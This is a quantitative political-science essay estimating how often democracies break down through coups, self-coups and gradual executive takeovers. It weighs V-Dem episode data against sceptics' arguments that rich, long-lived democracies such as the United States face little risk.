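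India shows how far an episode's start date can move between studies. Maerz and colleagues, using data to 2019, dated the start of its decline to 2002. Nord and colleagues, using data to 2025 and slightly adjusted rules, date it to 2009. Both dates are earlier than 2014, when Narendra Modi became prime minister, so neither supports attributing the whole episode to him.

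## Why episodes give a higher yearly risk than coups

The coup record gives an average democracy a yearly risk of about half a percent, while episodes of decline give a figure about five times as high. Most of the difference comes from what each count treats as an event, which is easier to see when both counts cover the same period and are divided by the same number of democracy-years.

### Five counts over one denominator

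The best period for the comparison is 1993 to 2019, because *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) gives separate totals from the ERT for those years, and Bermeo's list of coups in democracies covers all but the last five of them.

The denominator for 1993 to 2019 is roughly 2,450 democracy-years, or 91 democracies in an average year. Boese and colleagues count 4,374 democracy-years between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy was not already declining and so was at risk of starting to. They describe the numbers before and after the end of 1992 as fairly similar, which puts about 2,190 in the later period. Democracies already in decline also belong in the total, because they can still fall, and they account for 516 democracy-years over the full period. The at-risk count probably already includes the first year of each of the 96 episodes, which leaves 420. The later period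 had 61% of the episodes, and the same share of 420 is about 260, which brings the total to roughly 2,450.

The numerators come from several researchers:

- **Coups.** Bermeo lists 12 successful coups in democracies from 1993 to 2014. The later coups that might belong on her list all date from 2020 onwards.
- **Self-coups.** She counts five "executive coups" in democracies in the 1990s and one between 2000 and 2013. At most six therefore fall in the period.
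- **Gradual takeovers.** Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, identifies 26 cases of executive aggrandizement in democracies between 1989 and 2019 and reports that only a minority ended in breakdown through incumbent takeover. A minority of 26 is at most 12.
- **Breakdowns and onsets.** Boese and colleagues count 59 episodes that began in democracies from 1993, and 36 breakdowns.

The last two columns below are calculations, not published estimates. The yearly hazard, h, is the number of events divided by 2,450, and the 20-year risk is 1 − (1 − h)^20.

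| What counts as the event | Events, 1993–2019 | Yearly hazard | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful coup | 12 | 0.5% | 9% |
| A coup or a self-coup | up to 18 | 0.7% | 14% |
| A coup, a self-coup or a gradual takeover | up to 30 | 1.2% | 22% |
| Any democratic breakdown in the ERT | 36 | 1.5% | 26% |
| Any onset of decline in a democracy in the ERT | 59 | 2.4% | 39% |

The denominator could be wrong by a fifth or more. Boese and colleagues report that democracies avoided an onset in about 98% of at-risk years before 1993 and 97% afterwards. Because those shares are rounded, the later period could have had anywhere from about 1,900 to 2,360 at-risk years. An error here would change all five hazards by the same proportion, so there would still be about five onsets of decline and three breakdowns for every successful coup. Readers can count the exact denominator in the ERT,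 which the V-Dem Institute publishes as a file with one row for each country and year.

The numerators are a bigger worry. Bermeo uses Polity scores to decide which countries are democracies, while the ERT uses V-Dem's categories, so some of her 12 coups may have happened in countries that V-Dem would call autocracies. The finding by Maerz and colleagues that more than a third of breakdown episodes contained a coup offers a rough check, since a third of 36 is 12. Their share covers the years since 1946 and was probably higher during the Cold War, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that 12 is about right.

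The yearly risk of an onset is slightly higher than the table gives if the calculation excludes democracies that were already declining. There were 59 onsets in the remaining 2,190 country-years, which gives 2.7% a year, or 42% over 20 years. For 1900 to 2019, the same method gives 2.2% a year for onsets and 1.4% for breakdowns, so the figures do not depend much on starting in 1993.

The risk of a new episode has risen less than the raw counts suggest. Boese and colleagues stress that new declines in democracies went from 0.4 a year before 1993 to more than two a year afterwards, a more than fivefold increase. But the world had far more democracies after 1993. The yearly risk of a new decline per at-risk democracy rose from about 1.7% to 2.7%, or by a little over half. That is still a substantial deterioration, but most of the fivefold increase comes from the larger number of democracies.

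### What self-coups and gradual takeovers add

Counting self-coups adds power grabs by sitting leaders, which Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes. Bermeo's narrow count adds at most six events, but a wider definition would add many more. Chin and Wright's figures imply about fifteen self-coup attempts in the decade to 2024. At the overall success rate they report, about twelve of these would have succeeded, which equals the number of coups Bermeo counts over 27 years. However, a successful power grab does not always end a democracy.

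Zhu's thesis shows how much the definition matters. Zhu reasons that a coup cuts a leader's time in office short, so its mirror image, which Zhu calls an autocoup, must prolong it. This definition excludes leaders who gain power without trying to stay longer. Even Fujimori's closure of Peru's Congress in 1992 counts only from 1993, when the constitution allowed him to run again.

*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) combines eleven datasets with original coding to list 495 events between 1918 and 2019 in which 279 leaders in 132 countries expanded their power. Zhu kept 50 of the 279 leaders as cases and rejected the other 229 because they had not tried to extend their terms. Zhu found another 33 cases separately, for a total of 83.

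Both datasets need adjusting before they can give a yearly risk for democracies. Baturo and Tolstrup deliberately include both democracies and autocracies. They argue that leaders use similar methods in both, such as closing parliaments and evading term limits, and that a long takeover can change a country from one regime type to the other, as Chávez's did in Venezuela. Many of their 495 events therefore happened in countries that were already autocracies. The events also average 1.8 per leader, so counting events rather than leaders would record some takeovers more than once.

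In Zhu's data, 30 of the 83 autocoup attempts took place in democracies, compared with 99 of the 493 coup attempts. If the overall success rates of 77% for autocoups and about 50% for coups held in democracies, about 23 autocoups and 50 coups would have succeeded there. That is close to the ratio in Bermeo's counts, where there are at most half as many self-coups as coups. But Zhu and Bermeo count different things. The most common method in Zhu's data, with 37 cases, is changing the rules to allow re-election, and many Latin American leaders who did so left when their second term ended. Democracy survived in Brazil, where Fernando Henrique Cardoso left after his second term, and in Argentina, where a 1994 constitutional amendment allowed Carlos Menem to win a second term but the Supreme Court unanimously refused his request for a third.

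Of the 30 autocoup attempts in democracies, 29 took place in presidential systems. Part of the reason may be that presidents have more power to abuse, and in Zhu's statistical models, presidential democracies are more prone to autocoups. But prime ministers rarely face term limits, so most have no limit to evade. A count of leaders who overstay their terms will miss a prime minister who wins every election under rules he has rewritten.

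Laebens's definition includes such leaders. She counts an elected leader as aggrandizing if he tries to weaken the government's accountability to courts, legislatures and oversight bodies and, at about the same time, its accountability to voters and the opposition, without suspending democratic institutions altogether. She reasons that a government changing only one kind of accountability may be experimenting within democratic bounds, while a government attacking both probably wants to escape control.

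To find cases, she used five V-Dem indicators for courts, legislatures and oversight bodies and seven for elections, the press and civil society. A country became a candidate if it was a democracy when the leader was first elected and at least one indicator in each group had fallen significantly within five years, by a fairly lenient statistical test. She then checked candidates against Freedom House reports and press coverage where necessary, and removed countries that had not yet had a democratic change of leader.

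Laebens identifies cases by what leaders did, whereas the ERT identifies them by how far a country's democracy score fell, and the two suggest very different levels of danger from an aggrandizing leader. In the ERT, 77% of completed declines ended in breakdown. Fewer than half of Laebens's 26 cases ended in breakdown through incumbent takeover, and in most the leader was forced from office, through democratic procedures or otherwise. Part of the gap arises because she does not count breakdowns caused by soldiers who overthrew the aggrandizing leader. But the gap also supports the suspicion that the ERT's rate overstates the danger of early attacks on courts and the press.

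### What the remaining breakdowns and onsets add

Up to 30 of the 36 breakdowns could be coups, self-coups or gradual takeovers. The remaining six or more were not necessarily caused by one person or group. Democracies can also end through civil war, as in Libya, or through popular uprisings. A country near the line between democracy and autocracy can cross it because several institutions weakened a little, or because V-Dem's experts changed their ratings.

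Counting onsets instead of breakdowns adds 23 events, almost half the difference between 12 coups and 59 onsets. Democracy survived in 11 of them, including South Korea's decline between 2008 and 2016 and Benin's between 2007 and 2012. The other 12 had no known outcome when the data ended in 2019, and they are likely to raise the breakdown hazard. If they ended in breakdown as often as the completed episodes did, about nine more democracies would have fallen and the yearly hazard would be 1.8% rather than 1.5%. India was among the 12, and Nord and colleagues now class it as an autocracy.

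Elections are one reason that onsets and breakdowns differ so much. Hern and Jacob, in *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, identified 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which an incumbent who was eroding democracy, or that incumbent's party, sought another term. The incumbent side lost 22 of 54 elections (41%) in countries that were still democracies and 8 of 51 (16%) in autocracies. These are rates per election, so a leader who won three times appears three times, and incumbents who expected to lose may not have run. Even so, a leader who is eroding a democracy seems to face a considerable risk of defeat at each election, and that risk seems to shrink once he has turned the country into an autocracy.

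The yearly risk that an episode begins is the wrong number to compare with the yearly risk of a coup when estimating the danger from incumbents, because it includes declines that soldiers caused and declines that voters stopped. Self-coups and gradual takeovers together ended at most 18 democracies, or 0.7% a year. If incumbents were responsible for every breakdown that was not a coup, the total would be 24, or 1.0% a year and 18% over 20 years. That would be up to twice as many democracies as coups ended, which is a serious difference but much smaller than the fivefold gap between the two records.

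### A stock is not a yearly rate

Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in decline in 2025, about a quarter of the 179 that V-Dem covers. That count includes declines that began in earlier years, so a quarter is not the chance that a country starts to decline in a given year. Estimating that yearly risk requires the number of declines that begin during the year.

If declines begin at a steady rate, the number in progress is about equal to the number that begin each year multiplied by their average length. Between 1993 and 2019, 59 declines began in democracies, or about 2.2 a year. Since 1900, an episode has taken up 5.4 democracy-years on average (516 divided by 96). Multiplying the two gives about 12 democracies in decline at any one time, close to the 13 countries on Nord and colleagues' 2025 list that are still democracies.

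Those 13 are 15% of the world's 87 democracies. Used as a yearly hazard, 15% would give a democracy a 96% risk of decline within 20 years. The flow of 2.2 a year gives a hazard of 2.4%. The flow may have increased since 2019. Eight of the 13 joined the list in the last two annual reports, an average of four a year, although some of their declines began years earlier. Even at four a year, the hazard would be about 5%, a third of the mistaken 15%.

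### Why the hazards cannot be added

Adding the hazards of coups and gradual declines, as if they were separate dangers, counts most coups twice. The ERT tracks a country's score whatever made it fall, so a coup that ends a democracy usually appears as a breakdown too. Adding the table's figures of 0.5% for coups and 1.5% for ERT breakdowns would therefore overstate the risk, at 2.0% a year and 33% over 20 years.

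Mali illustrates the double counting. In March 2012, soldiers overthrew its elected government, which had become unpopular because of corruption, weak parties and a rebellion in the north. Bermeo lists this as a coup, and Boese and colleagues describe it as a failure both to avoid decline and to prevent breakdown. The same event therefore adds to the numerators of the coup hazard, the breakdown hazard and probably the onset hazard.

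Maerz and colleagues find that soldiers typically intervene near the end of an episode, so attributing the breakdown to them may hide who weakened the democracy first. In Egypt, Mohamed Morsi won the presidency in June 2012 and within months issued decrees giving himself wide executive and legislative powers. The army removed him in July 2013. Svolik's *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), a summary of his research for general readers, uses the case to show how coups and takeovers by elected leaders can both threaten the same country. The coup ended Egypt's experiment with democracy, and nobody can know whether Morsi would have ended it himself.

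Hazards can be added if a researcher assigns each breakdown to exactly one route. The total is then

h(breakdown) = h(coup) + h(takeover by the incumbent) + h(other causes)

The first three rows of the table were built this way, and Svolik's data have the same structure.

### Svolik's two routes to breakdown

Svolik's summary covers 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups ended 55 of the democracies (61%) and executive takeovers 27 (30%). Six others fell during civil wars and two in popular uprisings. That is 1.6 breakdowns for every coup, compared with three in the table for 1993 to 2019. Svolik finds that coups were the main way democracies ended during the Cold War, and all of the table's years come after it. The gap between the coup record and the breakdown record is therefore partly recent, and a forecaster who used Svolik's whole period would give coups twice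 the weight that recent decades justify.

A democracy's yearly coup risk drops from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after it has survived for about two decades. Svolik calls this lasting fall consolidation.

A risk of 1 in 33 a year compounds to 46% over 20 years, and a risk of 1 in 200 a year compounds to 9.5%. On these estimates, almost half of new democracies would have fallen to a coup before reaching the safer stage. The hazard in the table, which averages over democracies of every age, is also about 1 in 200 a year. Since the table includes many young democracies, the risk of a coup in old ones must have fallen below 1 in 200 a year if the pattern Svolik found still held after 1993.

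He finds no similar drop in the risk of a takeover by the incumbent. He argues this is because coups topple governments too weak to withstand organized violence, while takeovers come from governments strong enough to subvert the institutions meant to restrain them. Both are more common in poorer countries with stagnating economies. Coups are most likely in countries that the military used to rule, and takeovers in new democracies with rich natural resources or a presidential constitution.

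The evidence that takeover risk does not fall as democracies age is weaker than it may seem. With only 27 takeovers in more than two centuries, the data could easily miss a real decline. Svolik also observes that takeovers tend to happen in new democracies with certain features, which is a little hard to reconcile with the idea that age gives no protection. The data end in 2008, before most of the takeovers that now dominate the debate. The finding still justifies treating the risks of coups and takeovers separately.

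Boese and colleagues are sceptical of the idea of consolidation, because calling a democracy consolidated is a forecast, and such forecasts have often been wrong. They point to declines that began in the United States, India and Brazil, and to breakdowns in Hungary and Venezuela. They prefer to record what has happened so far and ask how each democracy avoided decline or survived it.

### What predicts a decline and what predicts its outcome

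Their two-stage model separates whether a democracy enters a decline from whether it then breaks down, because the two questions may have different answers.

The first stage uses every democracy-year outside an ongoing episode to estimate how the chance that a decline begins varies with a country's characteristics. The model is a probit, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, with a correction because onsets are rare.

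The second stage has a selection problem because declining democracies are not a random sample, and whatever led them into decline may also affect how they come out of it. The researchers therefore estimate two equations together. One uses 3,864 democracy-years to predict whether a country is in an episode. The other uses the 352 of those years that fall within episodes to predict whether democracy survives each year. To separate the two equations, they need factors that influence whether a country declines but not what happens next. They use the number of earlier declines in the country and the share of other countries moving toward or away from democracy. A critic could dispute both factors. For instance, a country that has survived an earlier decline may have learned from it, and a global wave of autocratization may make foreign governments less willing to put pressure on a leader who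 is already dismantling democracy.

| Characteristic | Linked to a lower risk that decline begins | Linked to a lower risk of breakdown once it has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Courts that constrain the executive | Yes | Yes |
| A legislature that constrains the executive | No clear link | No clear link |
| Long past experience of democracy | Yes | Yes |
| Higher income per person | Yes | No |
| More democratic neighbours | No | Yes |
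| No coup | Yes | Yes |

Countries with larger populations, and countries with a history of earlier declines, also had a higher risk of a new decline. Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims and warn that, with so few episodes, a handful of unusual cases could influence the results. The findings on courts and past experience held up when they changed the thresholds that define an episode.

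Courts seem to matter more during a decline than before one. Countries with even moderately strong courts had a low risk of entering a decline, and the risk was only slightly lower where courts were stronger. Once a decline was under way, countries with weak or middling courts had a much lower predicted chance of avoiding breakdown than those with strong courts. Boese and colleagues take this as support for the view that the judiciary is democracy's last line of defence. However, aggrandizing leaders usually attack the courts, so weak courts during an episode may mean that the leader is already succeeding. The study uses each country's scores from the previous year to reduce this problem, but a one-year lag does little when an episode lasts five or six years.

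The result for coups seems to conflict with the finding by Maerz and colleagues, an overlapping team, that coups are not associated with the start of a decline. Both can be true because most declines begin without a coup, but coups in democracies are so rare that even a few starting a decline would produce a strong statistical link. Unlike the other characteristics, coups are also measured in the same year as the decline. Since a coup normally lowers a country's EDI at once, some of the link is close to automatic.

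Past experience of democracy presents a similar puzzle. Boese and colleagues find that it goes with lower risk at both stages, while Svolik finds that a democracy's age protects it only against coups. Boese and colleagues do not separate declines caused by soldiers from those caused by elected leaders, so their result could come largely from protection against coups. Settling the question would require running the same model on incumbents alone, with even fewer cases. Still, using data that ended in 2019, the model put Tunisia and Nepal at considerable risk because they had little experience of democracy. The article came out in April 2021, and three months later Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament.

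Higher income is the clearest case of a characteristic that matters at only one stage. Rich democracies were less likely to start declining, but those that did were no more likely than poor ones to avert a breakdown. This may be because, as Boese and colleagues tentatively suggest, prosperity makes people less inclined to support politicians who would derail democracy, but matters less once such a politician is already doing so.

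## The case that rich, long-lived democracies face far less risk

The average hazards calculated so far mix countries like Sweden with countries like Niger. Sceptics of the alarm about backsliding would estimate the risk for the United States or France from the record of rich countries with long democratic histories. If wealth and age do protect democracies, the risk is low for these countries. Some sceptics add that V-Dem's expert scores exaggerate how far democracy has declined, which would mean the count of episodes is too high everywhere.

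### Treisman's estimate for the United States

Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi made the best-known version of the argument from wealth in 1997. They reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, the year before its army seized power. But when Turkey's democracy later broke down, the country was about 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975, according to *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022).

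In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), later revised as *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Treisman used survival models to estimate how a democracy's chance of failing in a given year depends on its characteristics and how long it has lasted. His predictors included income, economic growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns, the current democracy score and how democratic the neighbours were. In the model that used Polity scores, doubling a country's income cut its yearly risk by about a third, and each extra percentage point of growth cut it by 8%. Each past breakdown multiplied the risk by more than four. Inequality and a presidential constitution made no detectable difference.

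He then entered the United States' characteristics for the latest year in each dataset. The 20-year risks below are calculated from his yearly figures.

| What counts as failure | Yearly risk for the US | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falling below +6 on Polity | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Leaving V-Dem's democratic categories | 0.07% | 1.4% |
| Losing Freedom House's "free" rating | 0.6% | 11% |
| Failing the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, a record of basic electoral standards | 0.00002% | 0.0004% |

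On the Polity figures, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times more likely. The US economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the American risk to Chile's, which was only 11%. Treisman also found that, excluding foreign occupations, no democracy had failed with an income per person above about $26,000 or after lasting more than 52 years. The United States had an income per person of about $55,000 in 2018 and had been a democracy for at least 98 years on V-Dem's definition.

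Treisman's figures for these records have changed. In an earlier article for Good Authority, a political science site, he gave them as $22,000 and 65 years. The income record rose after Hungary's breakdown in 2018. The age record fell, and because new failures cannot lower a record, he must have changed the data or the way he counted.

Treisman's models did reasonably well on cases outside the data used to fit them. Using data to 2017, he listed the countries most at risk in 2019 and 2020. His twenty riskiest included four of the seven electoral democracies that failed in those years and all four countries that dropped out of the liberal category, though twenty is a generous list when V-Dem counts only a few dozen liberal democracies. He also fitted a simpler model to data through 1999, using only income and state capacity, to forecast the number of failures from 2000 to 2018. It predicted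 22 failures for Polity, which recorded 22, and 30 for the Lexical Index, which recorded 31. On this evidence, Treisman attributes much recent backsliding to the many poor countries that became democracies after the Cold War. The simpler model fit V-Dem's data less well, predicting 19 failures where V-Dem recorded 40.

Treisman also doubts two common explanations for why the United States might be in danger. One is that citizens are losing faith in democracy. He reanalysed a study of surveys from 1988 to 2017 and found that weaker public support preceded decline in electoral democracies but had no effect in liberal ones. In Poland, Hungary, Spain and the United States, support rose as the quality of democracy fell. The other explanation is that politicians have abandoned norms of restraint. The best study he could find covered Latin America, and its result depended on Argentina and Uruguay,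 where the military favoured dictatorship.

Income explains only part of the low American figures. With the Polity coefficient, a democracy at $55,000 has about a third of the risk of an otherwise identical one at $10,000. The 0.04% in the table is nearly forty times lower than the 1.5% breakdown hazard for the average democracy since 1993, so most of the gap must come from other characteristics, such as the country's long and unbroken democratic record. That record is a weaker basis for estimating the risk from incumbents, since Svolik found that age protects democracies only against coups. Treisman, who separated coups from takeovers by sitting leaders, found that long democratic experience went with fewer takeovers in two of his three datasets, but the effect in the third could have been chance.

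### Wealth and the survival of backsliding democracies

Brownlee and Miao studied 5,563 country-years between 1920 and 2019 and reached a similar conclusion about income, excluding wealth from oil and other natural resources. They report the chance that an average electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century survives for twenty years. The last column shows the equivalent constant yearly risk.

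| Income per person | Chance of surviving 20 years | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | just over 1 in 3 | about 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

The four yearly risks fall almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of income, and the line reaches zero at about $22,000. Above that income it predicts negative risks, a known weakness of the linear model that Brownlee and Miao use. The line supports the claim that rich democracies are much safer than poor ones, but it cannot give a sensible figure for a country at $55,000.

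They also estimate that democracies have been slightly safer overall since 2000 than before. The yearly chance of a coup in a democracy has dropped by 0.9 percentage points, while the chance of an executive takeover has risen by 0.6.

Their most provocative result is that most backsliding democracies survived. Between 2000 and 2019 they counted 30 countries with a period of backsliding and 28 breakdowns, but only eight cases of both. By that count, about 27% of backsliding countries lost their democracies, whereas 77% of completed episodes in the ERT ended in breakdown. Part of the difference arises because they count a country still declining in 2019 as a survivor. Their measure may also miss some backsliding. They found none before 20 of the 28 breakdowns, though more than half of those 20 were executive takeovers, where one would expect to see it.

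In *The Danger is Real*, Mounk (2022) accused Brownlee and Miao of trying to revive a long-dead consensus. Later events have supported them more than that charge suggests. They wrote in September 2022 that it was not hard to imagine "prosaic outcomes" for Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, Jarosław Kaczyński in Poland, Narendra Modi in India and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Voters have since removed three of these leaders or their parties from power. But a country can avoid a permanent dictator and still go a long time without fair elections. V-Dem classed Hungary as an autocracy for years before Orbán lost, and it now classes India as one too.

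### What a record without failures can prove

Before the 2020 US election, when Donald Trump was refusing to promise that he would accept the result, Przeworski put the probability that either side would fail to respect an election result at 1 in 1.8 million, much lower than any of these estimates. He reasoned that this probability falls quickly as a country gets used to changes of government, and that the United States had been through 22, a world record. The political scientist Andrew Little argued similarly on Twitter that the only democracies to have collapsed were far poorer and less well established than the United States.

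A reply came in Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post from the same year. It counts 1,076 democracy-years in countries that had been democratic for at least fifty years, with no return to dictatorship. Suppose each of those years carried the same independent risk p. The chance of seeing no failures in n years is (1 − p)^n, and the conventional 95% interval includes every value of p up to the one at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

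(1 − p)^1076 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.34%

The record is therefore compatible with any yearly risk from zero to 0.34%, or up to about 7% over 20 years. Ruling out everything above 1 in 1.8 million by the same method would take about 6.6 million elections without a refusal. An estimate that small must come almost entirely from the formula that Przeworski fitted to younger democracies. Because no old democracy has failed, there is no case that could show whether the formula still holds at 22 changes of government.

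The same problem affects Treisman's estimates, though less severely. His 0.04% and 0.07% are well within the range consistent with the record and may be right, but a risk five or eight times higher would fit the absence of failures just as well. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, with good reason, since the highest of the four estimates in his table is 30,000 times the lowest.

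The calculation also wrongly treats country-years as independent. A worldwide depression or a wave of imitation can endanger many democracies at once, as happened between the world wars. If old democracies tended to fall three at a time, a record with no failures would be consistent with a yearly risk of about 1%, because the 1,076 years would contain fewer separate chances of failure. Skeptonomics gives a range of 0.2% to 1% and says that the choice within the extremes is a matter of judgement. The upper part of that range depends on strong assumptions about clustering, so 0.34% is a better ceiling for ordinary times.

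The risk also depends on who is in office. An old democracy may be very safe under most presidents but in real danger under a few. Its average risk would then be tiny, but a poor guide to the risk in a year when one of those few was in office. Skeptonomics suggests that plausible assumptions could put the risk in such a year at 5% or 10%, though it does not claim to know the number. After losing the 2020 election, Trump pressed officials to overturn the result. American democracy did not break down because he failed, but his attempt was roughly what Przeworski thought would happen once in 1.8 million elections.

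### Have the experts grown gloomier?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) asked whether the global decline in democracy was partly an illusion. Most evidence for the decline comes from experts' answers to questions such as whether an election was free and fair. If those experts have become harsher judges, scores will drop even where nothing has changed. In Little and Meng's model, the change in a country's measured score is the true change plus any change in the bias that experts share.

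They therefore looked for facts that well-informed people would record the same way, such as who won an election and by how much. They argue that incumbents pack the courts and tame the press to stay in power, so those who have done so should win more often. Yet incumbent parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Of the 234 leaders who reached a term limit between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to evade it and 34 succeeded, with no clear trend over time. All 60 governed authoritarian or hybrid regimes. Evidence on the press was mixed. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008.

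Little and Meng combined twelve such indicators into an index, which has been roughly flat for twenty years in both democracies and autocracies. They do not claim that this disproves a global decline, and they accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods. But they think that subtler methods, if they worked, should produce more victories for incumbents. They suspect that heavy press coverage of backsliding, and worry about the United States in particular, has influenced experts' views. Treisman (2024) supports them in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, noting that vivid and much-discussed dangers seem more likely because they come to mind more easily.

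If the experts had all become slightly stricter, and a country's score fell by 0.01 a year as a result, the ERT would record an episode within ten years even if nothing had happened there.

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, defended V-Dem's scores, which several of them help to produce. They found nothing like a uniform drift. Between 2012 and 2022 the EDI fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11, and showed no significant change in more than 100. In the countries that declined, scores for freedom of expression and the treatment of civil society often fell, while scores for elections held up better. If the coders had simply become more pessimistic, most scores should have fallen in most countries.

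They also checked whether experts had lowered their own earlier ratings, which V-Dem allows. Fewer than 1.4% had changed any score since 2019, and those who did showed no lean toward pessimism. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because an expert who had become stricter without noticing would leave the old ratings alone and score new years more harshly, which would produce a false decline. Knutsen and colleagues concede that V-Dem's statistical model probably could not correct for a country's experts all becoming stricter together.

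Their criticism of the alternative index is more damaging. The median country-year lacks two of the twelve indicators, and several indicators are so easy to satisfy that a country can become much less democratic before its score changes. The indicator for term limits can even mislead. Rafael Correa's allies abolished term limits in Ecuador, which the index would record as a loss, but Recep Tayyip Erdoğan introduced them in Turkey while concentrating power. The two indices hardly measure the same thing, since the correlation between them is only 0.16 among countries with an EDI of at least 0.4.

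V-Dem's researchers later tested whether pessimism about global democracy affects how experts see the country they know best. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 of the project's experts, about a fifth of those coding in 2024. Of these, 88% believed that global democracy had declined over the past decade, and those who did were also more likely to see a decline in the country they knew best. To find out whether the first belief caused the second, the researchers asked a random half about global democracy before asking about that country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this half rated the trend in their country's democracy at 0.31, against 0.35 for the other half, a difference that could easily be chance.

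The survey also asked experts to rate the trend in local restaurant quality. Those who had first thought about global democracy rated it at 0.63 rather than 0.71, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that pessimism can affect experts' judgement of other subjects without affecting their judgement of democracy. The effects on the restaurant and democracy ratings are too close, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap too much, to support that reading with any confidence. One question before a survey is also a much weaker prompt for pessimism than years of headlines.

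*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, which predicts the existing indices from observable facts, is more persuasive. It finds that backsliding is real but began later and went less far than some of the indices suggest, and that the average level of democracy has either held steady or fallen modestly. That would make some of the 59 onsets counted from 1993 doubtful, particularly small declines near the 0.10 threshold, but it would not remove the large ones. In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) agree with their critics that backsliding and breakdown are happening in at least some countries, and their original article names Hungary and Venezuela.

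### The United States since 2025

The United States is the best available test of the sceptics' case because it is richer than any country that has lost its democracy, and its democracy is older. Its LDI score fell by 24% in 2025, the first year after an elected president returned to office. Since 2000, only coups and one self-coup have led to larger one-year falls.

Nord and colleagues rate American democracy as back at its 1965 level. Their measure of Congress's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in more than a century. Civil rights and freedom of expression fell to their lowest levels in sixty years. Election scores stayed stable, though Nord and colleagues add "for now".

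Sceptics have some reason to distrust such numbers. Polity cut the American score from 10 to 8 after Trump's election in 2016, lower than it had been when Southern states barred most Black citizens from voting, and to 5 in 2020. A 5 means that the country was no longer a democracy. Treisman rejects that coding, as do Little and Meng, who point out that Somalia and Haiti had the same score. If the coding were right, a rich, old democracy would have failed, so the rule that none ever has depends partly on a judgement about the United States, the country to which it is being applied. Experts are also most likely to be gloomy about American politics. V-Dem's 2025 scores are harder to dismiss, because its experts distinguished sharply between Congress, where they saw collapse, and elections, where they saw little change. Still, these are early ratings of a controversial year and could well be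 revised.

Even if the scores are accurate, they do not refute Treisman's main claim. He estimated the risk that the United States would stop being a democracy, and V-Dem still classes it as one. The scores also do not change the historical record of how often democracies of different incomes and ages have broken down.

Wealth and age may protect elections better than they protect courts, legislatures and civil liberties. In Treisman's data, the richest country to have fallen out of V-Dem's liberal democracy category was Poland in 2016, at $25,000, and the longest-lived was Portugal in 2020, after 44 years. The United States then fell out in 2025, with more than twice Poland's income and after more than half a century in the category. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that historically grounded theories would have pointed to the danger in the United States, although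 few people predicted it at the time.

Treisman's model includes each country's current score, so it can be used to estimate how much the decline matters. In the V-Dem version, a fall of 0.10 in the EDI multiplies the yearly risk of breakdown by about 3.6. Nord and colleagues list the United States among the autocratizing countries, which normally requires a total fall of at least that size. If none of the fall was already in his data, the American risk would rise from 0.07% to roughly 0.25% a year. A fall of 0.20 would raise it to about 0.9%, not far below the 1.5% for democracies in general. These estimates extend his formula to conditions that no rich democracy has faced, but they show that the reassuring estimate depended partly on the country's earlier high scores.

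The yearly risk for countries in ordinary times is also the wrong starting point for a country already in steep decline. Boese and colleagues found that wealth makes a decline less likely to begin but does not help a democracy survive one. Estimates of how often declines end in breakdown range from Brownlee and Miao's 27% to the ERT's 77%, and the figure is about a third (five of roughly 14) for current declines that followed a stable period. The United States has a longer democratic record than any of the countries that failed, and its courts, though under pressure, have not been captured. Both factors lowered the risk in the study by Boese and colleagues. A starting estimate somewhat below 27% therefore seems more defensible than either the ERT's rate or Treisman's fraction of a percent, though it covers the whole episode rather than a single year.

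The sceptics' case is strongest for countries such as Denmark or Sweden, which are rich, long democratic and not in decline. Applying the average breakdown hazard of 1.5% to them would overstate their risk at least fourfold, since the upper bound from the 1,076 failure-free years is 0.34%. For the United States, the next evidence will come from the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, the first nationwide vote for Congress since its scores fell. Little and Meng prefer to test whether incumbents still lose elections and accept defeat. If the president's party lost the House of Representatives and gave up control, the United States would pass that test, and Congress might regain some of its power to constrain him. A victory for his party would be harder to interpret, because parties also win fair elections. Interference with the count, or a refusal to seat the winners, would be evidence of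 breakdown that does not depend on expert judgement.

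## Turkey and Venezuela: gradual capture alongside failed coups

Turkey and Venezuela both lost their democracies to elected leaders, and in both countries soldiers tried to overthrow the leader and failed. A list of successful coups has no entry for either country after 1980. Unlike yearly rates, the two histories show whose help each leader needed, who refused it, and how he got around those who refused.

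### Turkey from 2002 to the breakdown of 2014

The Justice and Development Party (AKP) won Turkey's November 2002 election with 34% of the vote. It took almost two-thirds of the seats because most other parties fell short of the 10% needed to enter parliament. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became prime minister four months later, and his government promised democratic reforms to bring Turkey into the European Union. Maerz and colleagues write that human rights violations worsened once the EU stopped pressing for those reforms. They also cite evidence that the AKP was intimidating journalists from the start.

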